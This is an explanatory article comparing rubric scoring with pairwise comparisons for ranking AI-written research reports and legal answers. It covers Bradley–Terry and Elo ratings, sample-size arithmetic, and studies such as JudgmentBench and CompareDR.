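# Pairwise duels and rubric scores for comparing AI-generated reports

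## How a rubric score and a duel each produce a ranking

Deep research systems are AI systems that take a question, search for sources over many steps and write a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies offer them. Two systems given the same question will usually pick different sources and reach somewhat different conclusions, so there is no answer key for deciding which report is better. A person or, more and more often, another language model has to judge them.

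Evaluators mostly use either rubric scores or pairwise comparisons, also called duels. For a rubric score, a judge grades each report alone against a rubric, which is a fixed list of criteria with a rule for awarding points. In a duel, the judge reads two reports on the same question side by side and names the better one or declares a tie.

For example, six systems might each write a report, labeled A to F, on whether a city of 300,000 people should replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones by 2032.

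### Six reports and a 20-item rubric

A rubric for the bus question might have 20 items that the judge can mark pass or fail from the report alone. The report passes one item if it gives the purchase price of an electric bus, with currency and year, another if it says how winter affects the range, and a third if it makes a clear recommendation.

*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 203 everyday and professional research tasks built in this way. Experts wrote 4,014 items for it, an average of 19.8 per task. In an illustration about fictional subscription plans, one item requires the report to state that Plan A costs US$20 per month as of 30 June 2026, and another to identify the official pricing page as the source. Each item carries a weight between 0 and 1. A report's score is the total weight of the items it passes, divided by the total weight of all items.

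If the 20 bus items have equal weights, scores move in steps of 5%. Suppose the judge passes A, B and C on 18 items each, D on 15, E on 13 and F on 9. A, B and C tie at 90%, but they may not be equally good. A may have failed two items on cost, while C failed one on winter range and one on sources. Even if both pass the price item, A may build a whole budget on the figure while C mentions it only in passing. Unequal weights would break many such ties based on the importance of the items each report missed, but the scores would still not reflect how well a report met the items it passed.

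A coarse scale can hide differences that a direct comparison picks up. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether AI judges can recognise a reply that makes suitable use of a user's history. Five judges saw 403 pairs, each with one right reply and one that contained a matched error. When they scored the replies singly from 1 to 5, the right reply scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9% and scored lower in about 1%. When the same judges compared the replies directly, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time. Breaking every tie with a coin toss would have brought the single scores to only about 81%. However, these were chatbot replies judged on one quality, and a five-step scale is cruder than a 20-item rubric.

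A scale with more steps may not help if the judge uses only a few of them. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked language models to rate political texts from 1 to 9 and found that the ratings clustered on a few values. For one set of campaign advertisements, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave most texts either a 1 or an 8. Pairwise comparisons produced better measurements than these raw ratings. An absolute method did better still. It averaged the numbers on the scale, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. Some of the apparent weakness of absolute scoring therefore comes from asking for one whole number and discarding the probabilities of the others.

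### The same reports in a round robin

A round robin compares every report with every other. With n reports there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so six reports make 15. Some judges favour the report shown first, or the one shown second, so evaluators often run each pair in both orders. For six reports that makes 30 duels, or 90 with three trials of each. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) also counts n(n−1) duels in a single round, and multiplies this by the number of judge models.

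Grading each of the six reports three times takes 18 rubric gradings, compared with 90 duels. Because the judge reads two reports in every duel, the duels require 180 readings and the gradings only 18. With 20 reports, the same design needs 1,140 duels or 60 gradings. Licht and colleagues point out that the work grows with the number of reports, n, for single scores and with n² for all pairs, unless the evaluator samples a fixed number of opponents for each item. A less laborious first round that picks a shortlist can also reduce the number of duels.

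Suppose the 90 duels on the bus reports, none of them tied, come out like this:

| Report | Rubric items passed | Rubric score | Duels won, of 30 | Win rate | Elo strength (average = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 90% | 27 | 90% | +390 |
| B | 18 | 90% | 22 | 73% | +207 |
| C | 18 | 90% | 17 | 57% | +57 |
| D | 15 | 75% | 13 | 43% | −57 |
| E | 13 | 65% | 8 | 27% | −207 |
| F | 9 | 45% | 3 | 10% | −390 |

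The duels give different ranks to the three reports that tied on the rubric. Report A has 90% in two columns, but the figures measure different things. One is the share of the 20 requirements that A met, and the other is the share of duels it won against these five opponents.

### From wins to strengths

The last column comes from an idea in psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people who compare the same two specimens on different occasions do not always give the same answer. The quality a person sees in a specimen, such as a piece of handwriting, varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. The better specimen wins nearly every time when the two typical values are far apart, but the worse one wins fairly often when they are close, so the share of wins shows how far apart the values are.

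In Thurstone's simplest case, the impressions of all specimens vary equally and independently. The distance between two specimens is then √2 times the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the share of wins. If one specimen wins 75% of the time, that point is 0.67, so the distance is about 0.95 standard deviations of a single specimen's impressions. If one specimen always wins, the method gives no finite distance, and we can conclude only that it is far ahead of its rival.

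Most tournaments of AI outputs use a close relative of this method, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength p and sets

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

If B has strength 3, C has 2 and D has 1, then B should beat C in 3/5 of duels (60%), C should beat D in 2/3 (67%), and B should beat D in 3/4 (75%). The last figure follows from the other two, so the model can predict a duel between two reports that have never been compared directly. In practice, a program starts with the observed wins and losses and looks for the strengths that make them most likely. Licht and colleagues write the formula with exponentials, e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ), which is the same model with each strength on a logarithmic scale.

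An Elo rating, familiar from chess, uses that logarithmic scale, with 400 points for each factor of ten in the odds. A lead of 100 points means odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% chance of winning (1.78/2.78). A lead of 200 points means about 76%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The table sets it at the average of the six reports.

A leads B by 183 points there, which gives a predicted win rate of 74%. Suppose A actually won five of its six duels with B, or 83%. The model's predictions can differ from the actual results because six strengths have to fit 15 pairs at once, and sometimes no set of strengths fits well. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents AI judges whose verdicts run in a circle, with one answer beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. If all three wins come by the same margin, the Bradley–Terry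 model gives the three answers equal strengths, so someone who looked only at the ratings would think they were evenly matched and miss the circle.

### How many duels a difference needs

Winning five of six duels against B is only weak evidence that A is the better report. Two equally good reports would produce a split at least that lopsided, in one direction or the other, about 22% of the time, even if the judge's verdicts were independent. A method's resolution is the smallest difference in quality that it can detect reliably with a given number of judgements, and six duels can reliably detect only large differences.

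The standard formula for the sampling error of a share, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies to tests of language models, is

standard error = √(s(1−s)/n),

where s is the observed share and n the number of independent observations. A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side. Around a win rate of 50%, six duels give an interval of plus or minus 40 percentage points, and 30 duels give 18. To get down to 5 points, n must be at least 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², which is 385. Halving the interval again, to 2.5 points, takes four times as many duels.

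Even 385 duels is an optimistic estimate of how many are needed to tell two systems apart. Suppose one system truly wins 55% of its duels against another, a lead of about 35 Elo points. In half of experiments of that size, the observed rate will fall below 55% and the interval will include 50%. Detecting the lead in 80% of experiments takes about 785 duels, according to the power formula Miller gives for planning tests. The same calculation applies to rubric scores. In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models' average scores 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, even when both models answer the same questions and the analysis uses the difference on each one.

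All these numbers depend on the observations being independent, but repeated verdicts on one question are not, because they share the question, the two reports and the judge's leanings. If the bus question suits A's strengths, A has that advantage in every trial. Repeating the trial reduces uncertainty about how this judge rules on this pair, but adds little information about other questions.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of observations. If N verdicts have a correlation of ρ, they are worth N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ however large N grows. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when an AI judge rated the same item ten times, so the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated judge, doubling the ratings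 to twenty raised the value only from 1.81 to 1.89.

Very small correlations also matter when the target is large. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to calculate how many correlated judgements equal a given number of independent ones. Matching 385 independent judgements takes about 625 if the correlation across the whole set is 0.001, and no number is enough if it is 0.0026. Using a group of different AI judges also helps less than its size suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates.

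The remedy is to add new questions and analyze all the verdicts on one question as a group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, accounts for this grouping by resampling whole groups when it estimates the error. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the grouped standard error was three times the naive one.

Repeating the grading also does little to make rubric verdicts more accurate. Wang and colleagues had their chosen AI judge grade the same reports three times and got identical verdicts on 98.8% of items. Yet the judge agreed with human experts on only 84.25% of items, and a majority vote over the three runs raised that to just 84.33%. Across 11 judge configurations, voting never added more than 0.42 percentage points. At about 84% accuracy, roughly three verdicts in a 20-item rubric are wrong. Some of these errors will cancel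 out when two reports are compared, but a one-item lead is still weak evidence that one report is better.

### Relative or absolute, itemised or overall

"Rubrics versus pairwise comparison" involves two separate choices, though people often treat it as one. A judgement can be absolute (one report at a time) or relative (one report against another). It can also be itemised (a verdict on each criterion) or overall (a single verdict on the whole), and all four combinations exist.

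| | One report at a time | Two reports side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall verdict** | A single mark from 0 to 100 | "A", "B" or "tie" |
| **Itemised verdicts** | 20 pass/fail items | A preference on each criterion |

The two prompts in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) belong in the top row. One tells the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then return only a whole number from 0 to 100. The other shows two responses and requires a choice, allowing a tie only if they are truly indistinguishable. *LifeSearch* belongs in the bottom left. The comparative half of the benchmark in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) belongs in the bottom right. Its judge compares two research reports under written guidelines for the task and gives one of five answers for each guideline, from clearly worse to clearly better.

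Many experiments switch from scoring to comparing and from itemised to overall judgement at the same time, which makes their results harder to interpret. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare lawyers' itemised rubric scores with the same lawyers' overall preferences. They acknowledge that their design cannot fully tell whether a difference comes from the ease of comparing or from qualities that no list of items captures. The same question arises among school examiners, who call the method comparative judgement. *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* concedes that it is not entirely clear why the method works as well as it does. The method's proponents credit the combination of holistic and relative judgement.

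*CriterAlign* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of side-by-side comparison from the effect of itemised criteria. The task was to predict which of two pieces of code people would prefer. A judge that gave one overall verdict on each pair was right 60.4% of the time. A method that applied generated criteria to each piece alone and then compared totals reached 55.0% at best. When the judge applied criteria from the same method to both pieces side by side, accuracy rose to 61.8%. Here, moving from absolute to relative judgement raised accuracy by almost 7 points, and itemising the comparison raised it by 1.4. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found a similar pattern among human experts, who judged paintings overall and on several separate dimensions. On every dimension, the experts agreed with each other more when comparing pairs than when rating paintings singly, and the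 gain was largest for the overall judgement.

The code experiment favoured a judge that compares two things, because its target was also a preference between two things. That advantage can vanish when the target is a grade. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading written legal answers, describes a study of 205 student scripts from four US law exams. An AI judge with the professor's rubric tracked the professor's grades closely, and it did no better when it compared scripts in pairs using the same rubric.

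One method can also appear better because it uses more judgements. Benton and Gallacher's *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* used 150 school essays that examiners had both compared in pairs and marked several times. It tested how well each set of scores predicted the pupils' results on other assessments, and concluded that any advantage of comparison over marking could be due to the number of judgements behind each score. A fair test therefore gives both methods the same number of judgements, so comparing 90 duels with 18 gradings is not a fair test.

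### What a score means and what a win means

Every system can get a low rubric score. On *LifeSearch*, the best of 12 systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%, and ten of the 12 scored below 50%. A round robin of duels among the same systems would also have produced a leader, but the win rates would not have shown that the leader left more than a third of the weighted requirements unmet. A judge in a duel must name a winner or a tie, even if both reports invent their citations.

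A report's win rate also depends on which other reports are in the pool. Suppose D won one duel against A, one against B and two against C in the bus tournament. Removing E and F would then lower D's win rate from 43% to 22%, even though the report is unchanged. Fitted strengths account for the quality of the opponents, but they still measure a report relative to its pool. Nagl objects to bare preferences in exams because they give no reasons and no grade that holds when the group of candidates changes. He also points out that grades can correlate perfectly with the correct ones while every grade is three points too high. This error doesn't affect the ranking, but it can change whether a candidate near the pass mark passes.

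An "absolute" score is given without reference to other reports, but it still depends on how hard people make the rubric. Wang and colleagues tightened the rubrics of tasks that turned out too easy. A more lenient team could have published higher percentages for the same 12 systems.

Rubric results carry more information than a preference in one respect. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a preference between two reports can be worked out from their rubric scores, but the criteria each report met can't be recovered from a preference. Still, a preference derived from scores can't replace a real duel. For A, B and C it is only a tie, and the judges in *TrustJudge* sometimes preferred an answer side by side that they had scored lower than its rival when grading each alone.

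### Ranking reports and ranking systems

The bus tournament ranks six reports, but it provides little evidence of how the six systems that wrote them compare. Another question might suit a different system, and the same system might write a worse report on its second try.

A ranking of reports suits a reader who needs the best available answer to the bus question, but a city council deciding which system to buy needs a ranking of systems, which takes many questions. Wu and colleagues ran nine systems on 40 questions, which gave 360 reports. The nine reports on each question make 36 pairs, or 1,440 pairs in all, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. The researchers fitted a strength for each report relative to the other eight on its question, combined these strengths with rubric scores, and then averaged each system's results over the 40 questions.

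Averages like these can hide variation between tasks and between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol led *LifeSearch* by more than 7 points, yet its average score was below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks. Lower in the ranking, the order was less reliable. Wang and colleagues ran every system three times, and Tencent's Hy4 Preview averaged 49.7% against 49.2% for GLM-5.3. That gap was smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.9 and 1.2 points respectively.

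Duels would need many comparisons to do better at that distance. Giving each pair of systems its own interval of plus or minus 5 points takes about 385 different questions per pair. Six systems form 15 pairs, so the total is 5,775 pairs of reports, or 11,550 duels if each pair of reports is judged in both orders. A Bradley–Terry fit lowers the requirement because it also uses A's results against C to compare A with B, but this works only to the extent that a single strength per system describes how the judge chooses.

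## Lawyers grade AI-written legal work by both methods

*JudgmentBench*, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, comes close to a fair comparison of duels and rubrics because it used the same judges, the same kind of material and almost the same number of judgements for both methods. Fifty-one practising lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences on AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks.

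### Thirty tasks at three levels of quality

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of 100 tasks that Harvey, a legal AI company, put together in 2024. Sixteen of the 30 concern transactions and 14 concern litigation. One task is to rewrite a warrant agreement's indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to make a chart of the harms that a witness described in a deposition. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it. The rubrics have 2 to 26 criteria, with an average of 13. Some criteria add points for things a good answer should contain, and others take points off for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

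To test which method ranks answers better, Yang and colleagues needed answers whose relative quality they already knew. Court results don't reliably show quality, because the facts of a case can make a strong brief lose or a weak one win, so the researchers created the differences themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer from a prompt that listed six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The prompt set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and was otherwise unchanged. The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level, 4,500 in all, and the lawyers judged 2,274 of them.

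A lawyer with more than 30 years in transactional practice had reviewed several ways of varying the answers' quality, including different model sizes, and found that prompting gave the most realistic differences. As a further check, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring levels. It preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. The levels therefore differ on average but overlap considerably.

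### How the lawyers worked

Eleven of the lawyers worked at two US firms and took part through their firms' pro bono programmes. The data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Their experience ranged from 3 to 35 years, with a median of 10.

Each lawyer received the tasks in random order, with three answers per task, one from each quality level. Lawyers alternated between the two methods, scoring the three answers against the rubric on one task and comparing all three possible pairs on the next. They had to pick a winner in each pair because the interface offered no tie. Lawyers could skip a task outside their field, but skipping did not let them avoid a method.

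The same lawyers therefore used both methods, but no lawyer used both on the same task. Snorkel AI's summary of the experiment by Yang and colleagues wrongly says that every item has a rubric score and a preference from the same expert. Chance decided which method a lawyer used for each task, so the alternation doesn't bias the comparison. Keeping the methods on separate tasks also prevented a lawyer's score for an answer from influencing a later preference, but it means nobody can check whether one lawyer's scores and preferences agree on the same three answers.

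The lawyers spent about 242 hours on the work. In the latest version of the paper, the researchers value that time at $48,500, or about $200 an hour. In the first version, they assumed a billing rate of $1,000 an hour, for a total of $242,000.

### Two measures of the same judgements

Yang and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the intended order in two ways:

| | Preferences | Rubric scores | Difference (95% interval) |
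|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% | 12.7 points (6.7 to 18.6) |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | |

The researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each task as a whole. They pooled all the lawyers' preferences on a task and fitted a Bradley–Terry strength for each of the three levels. For the rubric, they averaged the scores at each level. They compared each order with the intended one. The correlation is 1 if all three levels are in the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Guessing would give an average of zero.

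The win rate is the share of individual comparisons in which a lawyer preferred the higher-level answer or gave it the higher score, with tied scores counted as half a win.

On the first measure, preferences look almost perfect and rubrics almost useless. On the second, preferences are right two times in three and rubrics slightly more than half the time. The measures differ so much because pooling judgements magnifies a small tendency to be right. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 preferences (1,530 divided by 90). If 17 judgements were independent, a majority would be right about 93% of the time at the preferences' rate of 66.9%, but only about 64% of the time at the rubrics' rate of 54.2%. Pooling would thus widen the gap between the methods from 13 points to 29.

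The calculation simplifies by treating every task as equally hard and every lawyer as equally good, and by ignoring that one lawyer supplied all three preferences on a task. The number of preferences per pair also varied, from 11 to 23. Still, the calculation comes close to the observed results. When the preferences were pooled, "good" ranked above "intermediate" on 28 of the 30 tasks, "excellent" above "good" on 25, and "excellent" above "intermediate" on 29, so 91% of these comparisons came out in the right order. The assumption of independence also fits the data fairly well. Two independent verdicts that are each right 66.9% of the time would agree in 55.7% of cases, and the lawyers' verdicts on the same pair of levels agreed in 55.3%.

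Pooling affects rubric scores differently because the researchers averaged them instead of counting votes. As more lawyers contribute scores, the average increasingly reflects what the criteria reward. If that differs from the intended quality, extra scores will only make the wrong order more certain. Random guessing would order each pair correctly on an average of 15 tasks. In this experiment, the average scores put "good" above "intermediate" on 18 tasks, "excellent" above "good" on 16 and "excellent" above "intermediate" on 17.

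Russell Yang, the study's lead author, warned in a talk on the work that the rank correlation depends on sample size. Judges who are right only 51% of the time would produce a perfect correlation if there were enough of them. By the calculation used above, it would take roughly 5,500 such votes to match the 93% that 17 lawyers' votes reach here. The rank correlation is the relevant figure for a benchmark that pools many judgements, but the 66.9% is more relevant to someone relying on one lawyer's opinion of two drafts.

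### The time saved depends on the number of answers

Lawyers took about 40% as long to choose between two answers as to score one answer with a rubric. Three answers make three pairs, so a lawyer needed about 6 minutes to compare every pair and 14 minutes to score every answer. At the same speeds, comparing pairs would no longer save time with six answers, because the 15 pairs would take about 29 minutes and the six rubric scores about 28 minutes. With ten answers, comparing every pair would take 86 minutes and scoring every answer would take 47 minutes.

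Even those figures may understate how long duels usually take. A lawyer comparing A with B, then A with C, then B with C reads two new texts in the first duel, one in the second and none in the third. Duels between unfamiliar texts would probably take longer. The median of under two minutes also suggests that many lawyers skimmed, which the instructions allowed them to do with the reference documents.

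### Why the rubrics missed the order

The lawyers' totals spread across the whole range, so the result can't be explained by rubrics so easy that all three levels scored near the top. The rubrics did separate answers from one another, but the differences in score mostly didn't match the quality levels.

Scores on single criteria help explain this result. For each criterion that awards points, Yang and colleagues compared every scored answer at one level with every scored answer at another. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties. Even between "excellent" and "intermediate", the answer intended to be better earned more points in only 14.1% of comparisons, the same in 75.4% and fewer in 10.5%. Excluding ties, it earned more points 57% of the time. The equivalent figures were 55% for "excellent" against "good" and 53% for "good" against "intermediate". The comparisons mix scores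 from different lawyers, so some of the differences come from how strictly each lawyer marked.

The rubrics produced ties even though most of their criteria were relevant. The researchers examined five rubrics with 84 items and found that 67 of the items matched one of the six qualities in the prompt. Most of those concerned completeness. In the deposition task, for example, the rubric gives points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript. Three answers written by the same model from the same documents will often mention the same phrases and so tie, even if their reasoning differs in quality.

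Penalties had little effect on the lawyers' results. When the researchers removed them all and recalculated the averages, the number of tasks in the right order rose from 18 to 19 for "good" against "intermediate" and from 17 to 19 for "excellent" against "intermediate", and stayed at 16 for "excellent" against "good".

Deductions mattered far more when GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics. Its positive points rose with quality, from an average of 9.4 for "intermediate" answers to 9.9 for "good" and 10.3 for "excellent". But its penalties also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the "excellent" answers scored lowest. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which "excellent" beat "intermediate" from 37% to 83%, and the share on which it beat "good" from 23% to 57%. Penalties probably rose because answers with more analysis contain more statements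 to penalise. The prompt also instructed the model to count every occurrence of a fault, so a long answer could lose points several times for the same kind of fault.

The lawyers' rubric scores matched the intended order better on litigation tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.429, than on transactional tasks, where it was −0.094. For their preferences, the correlation was 0.964 on litigation tasks and 0.858 on transactional tasks. Yang has said the study was too small to establish differences between types of task.

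### AI graders show a larger gap

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight language models as judges, and all eight recovered the intended order better through preferences. The win rates for five of them, with the lawyers for comparison, were:

| Judge | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
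| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

With the rubric, four of these five models did worse than chance, and none did better than the lawyers. In duels, four of the five beat the lawyers, some by a wide margin.

Claude Opus 4.8 is not necessarily a better judge of legal work than a practising lawyer, because the right answer in this test is the level named in the prompt, and a language model may be good at recognising what another model does when asked for "excellent" work. Claude models might have an advantage because a Claude model wrote the answers, although Gemini's 82% shows that another company's model can also do well. The AI judges' opinions also differed from the lawyers'. The order of the three levels from GPT-5.4's duels had an average correlation of only 0.375 with the order from the lawyers' duels, compared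 with 0.611 for GPT-5.4-mini.

### How much of the advantage goes with length

If answers written to be "excellent" also tend to be longer, a judge who prefers longer text will often choose the intended winner. The researchers tested this in a length-reversal experiment, which made the intended winner the shorter answer. They associate about 66% of the preference advantage above chance with length.

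If this applies to the lawyers' results, roughly 11 of the 17 or so points by which their 66.9% exceeds chance would be associated with length, leaving 6. A judge with only those 6 points would be right about 56% of the time, close to the rubric's 54%. A majority of 17 such judgements would be right about 68% of the time instead of 93%. More duels would not separate quality from length, because pooling judgements amplifies a shared preference for length as well as a shared ability to recognise quality.

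However, an association with length does not prove bias. The prompt asks for depth and completeness, which take words, so some of the extra length is likely to be substance that a careful reader would value. Length may also raise the rubric scores, since a longer answer has more chances to include what a criterion requires. The 56% is therefore a rough guide to how much is in doubt, not a corrected result.

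A second analysis also points to surface features. The researchers tried to predict each preference from differences in word count, sentence and word length, readability, and the number of headings and list items. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. The judges rank in the same order by how often they chose the intended winner in duels (70%, 67% and 60%). Three judges are too few to establish a pattern, but this is the order one would expect if the quality levels differ partly in surface features and judges who respond to those features choose the intended winner more often.

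### Quality levels made by a prompt

The comparison depends on whether the intended order is the true order of quality. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) describes legal quality as contested, meaning that experts may reasonably disagree about which response is better. On that view, a lawyer may have had sound reasons for preferring a "good" answer to an "excellent" one, but the experiment would still count the choice as a mistake.

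Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the intended winner in 74.3% of their duels, but those with 20 years or more did so in only 55.7%. The most experienced group had just seven lawyers, so the difference could be chance. Senior lawyers may also value something other than the six qualities in the prompt, or dislike the extra length.

The check with GPT-5.4 adds less support than it seems to, because it used duels, one of the two methods being compared. It confirmed that a judge could tell the levels apart when comparing answers side by side. The researchers did not check whether a judge could also tell them apart when grading one answer at a time.

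They did address another objection, that real answers are rarely better or worse in all six respects. They generated answers with mixed profiles, stronger in some qualities than others, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs by both methods. Its preferences favoured the answer with the higher average profile 58% of the time, and its rubric scores did so 45% of the time. That 13-point gap is about 3 points smaller than the gap for neighbouring levels in the main experiment, with an interval from 9 points smaller to 3 points larger. The advantage of preferences therefore doesn't seem to depend on one answer being better in all six qualities. But a prompt still produced the differences between answers, and only one AI model judged them.

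### Which change helped

Snorkel AI also writes in its summary that the experiment by Yang and colleagues "isolates the methodology itself as the variable". That is true only if "methodology" covers both the change from itemised to overall judgement and the change from absolute to relative judgement. Lawyers in the experiment never gave an answer a single overall mark or compared two answers criterion by criterion. Either method might have captured much of what the rubrics missed. With a single mark, for instance, lawyers could have rewarded good reasoning that no criterion mentioned.

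It is also unclear how good the rubrics were. At a talk on the work of Yang and colleagues, an audience member asked whether the rubrics were simply not good enough. Yang replied that Harvey's experts had written them, which made them more rigorous than most, but that a full answer would need a comparison with the best possible rubrics. The rubrics date from 2024, before the model that wrote the answers existed. Rubrics designed to separate three versions by the same model might have included more criteria about reasoning and fewer about coverage. The experiment shows that good professional rubrics can miss differences that the same lawyers notice when comparing answers side by side, but it doesn't show that every rubric would miss them.

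### The researchers' case for keeping rubrics

Yang and colleagues recommend preferences as the default for ranking legal work but don't want evaluators to abandon rubrics. A rubric can show, for example, that an answer lost points because it overlooked a filing deadline, and someone who disagrees can check that verdict. This matters when a firm has to explain to a client or regulator what it measured. The researchers conclude that rubrics are weaker summaries of overall quality than people often assume but remain useful for analysis.

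They also suggest combining the two methods. A judge could read the rubric before a duel as a reminder of what to look for, without adding up points. Or researchers could look for criteria that would reproduce a large set of preferences, so that the rubric reflects what experts choose rather than what they think of in advance.

The study supports the case for rubrics in one respect. Because the researchers had a record of every rubric item, they could trace the failure of the rubric scores to tied criteria and to GPT-5.4's deductions. The preferences came with only optional comments, so the researchers needed a separate experiment to find out how closely the preferences followed length.

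## Nine research systems and 360 reports scored alone and in pairs

The lawyers judged answers that one model had written to three preset levels of quality. *CompareDR*, which Wu and colleagues released in November 2026, uses reports from nine deep research systems, each written as well as the system could manage. An AI judge assesses the reports both alone and in pairs, but the two methods mostly cover different qualities, so the overall ranking can't show which method works better. Two further tests compare the methods more directly, one using human preferences and the other using reports that the researchers deliberately changed.

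The 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, come from three older benchmarks: 22 from DeepResearch Bench II, 12 from ResearchRubrics, and six from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's opening example, the task is to assess Japan's market for elderly consumers up to 2050. One report estimates total demand under three scenarios, while another divides older people into groups and looks for business opportunities in each.

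### Requirements alone, analysis side by side

Wu and colleagues chose a method for each criterion based on whether the judge needs to see one report or two. A judge can tell from a single report whether a spending estimate states its population and assumptions, so requirements like this were scored from 1 to 5 on each report alone. The pair guidelines covered questions that require comparing two reports, such as whether three demand scenarios help the reader more than a breakdown of consumer groups.

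| Quality | What the judge looks for | Single-report criteria | Pair guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Does the report do what the task asked? | 669 | 0 |
| Evidence | Are the sources good, and do they support the claims? | 106 | 38 |
| Reasoning | Is the analysis deep and are its inferences valid? | 0 | 98 |
| Synthesis | Do the findings add up to a useful answer? | 0 | 67 |
| Readability | Is the report clear and well organised? | 1 | 120 |
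| Total | | 776 | 323 |

Language models drafted the criteria, largely from the older benchmarks' rubrics, and three people reviewed them before the judge evaluated any report.

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) divides the work similarly. Its judges check coverage against a list, look for contradictions within one report, and assess depth of analysis by comparing the report with a reference report. Agreement with people reached 100% for coverage and 92.5% for depth, whereas plain marks from 1 to 5 had agreed with people less than half the time. Some of that gain probably came from asking narrower questions and using two AI judges rather than from comparison.

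In early experiments by Du and colleagues, reports graded alone all got high marks. Their method, RACE, therefore has the judge mark each report alongside a fixed reference report. The final score is the report's mark divided by the sum of the two marks, so 50% means the two reports got equal marks.

In a *CompareDR* duel, a language model first maps each report's claims, noting which passages they come from and how they support one another. For each guideline, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, uses the maps to find the relevant passages in both reports and lists up to three important differences. It then gives its verdict on the five-step scale, with a reason. When judging readability, it reads both reports in full without the maps. If a verdict depends on a doubtful fact, a second model, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, looks up the source. The duels roughly resemble comparisons with fixed anchors and a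 reason for each criterion, which Nagl noted in October 2026 were still untested in legal grading.

Each task has nine reports, so the 776 single-report criteria produce 6,984 marks. The 323 guidelines produce 23,256 verdicts because each applies to 36 pairs of reports in both orders.

### One total from two kinds of mark

To combine the results, Wu and colleagues convert the marks from 1 to 5 into 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and average them within each quality. For the duels, they fit an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and distinguishes slight wins from clear ones. The model gives each report an expected score from 0 to 100 against the other reports on its task. Where a quality has both kinds of score, each counts for half. Responsiveness and Evidence each make up 30% of the total, and Readability and Insight each make up 20%. Insight is the average of Reasoning and Synthesis.

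On most tasks, single-report marks make up about 45% of the total score and duels about 55%, even though 71% of the criteria apply to single reports. Most tasks have only one guideline for comparing evidence in pairs, and it counts as much as all the task's single-report evidence checks combined.

Responsiveness scores average 84.7 across the nine systems. Reasoning scores always average 50.0, however good the reports are, because one report's gain in a duel is another's loss.

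An earlier run with seven systems shows how much a system's score can depend on the others in the pool. Five systems have identical Responsiveness scores in both runs, which suggests that the judge scored the same reports from them. But all five have lower Readability scores in the nine-system run. Claude's fell from 53.6 to 45.3 and Gemini's from 40.8 to 33.4. The new pool contained two more systems and new reports from LongCat, whose Readability score rose from 33.0 to 66.6.

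In the nine-system ranking, ChatGPT Deep Research leads with 83.08, followed by LongCat-DeepResearch with 82.62 and Kimi with 78.86. Claude is fourth with 66.93, and Qwen is last with 38.45. LongCat is well ahead of ChatGPT in Reasoning and Synthesis but behind in Readability, so moving five percentage points of weight from Readability to Insight would put LongCat first.

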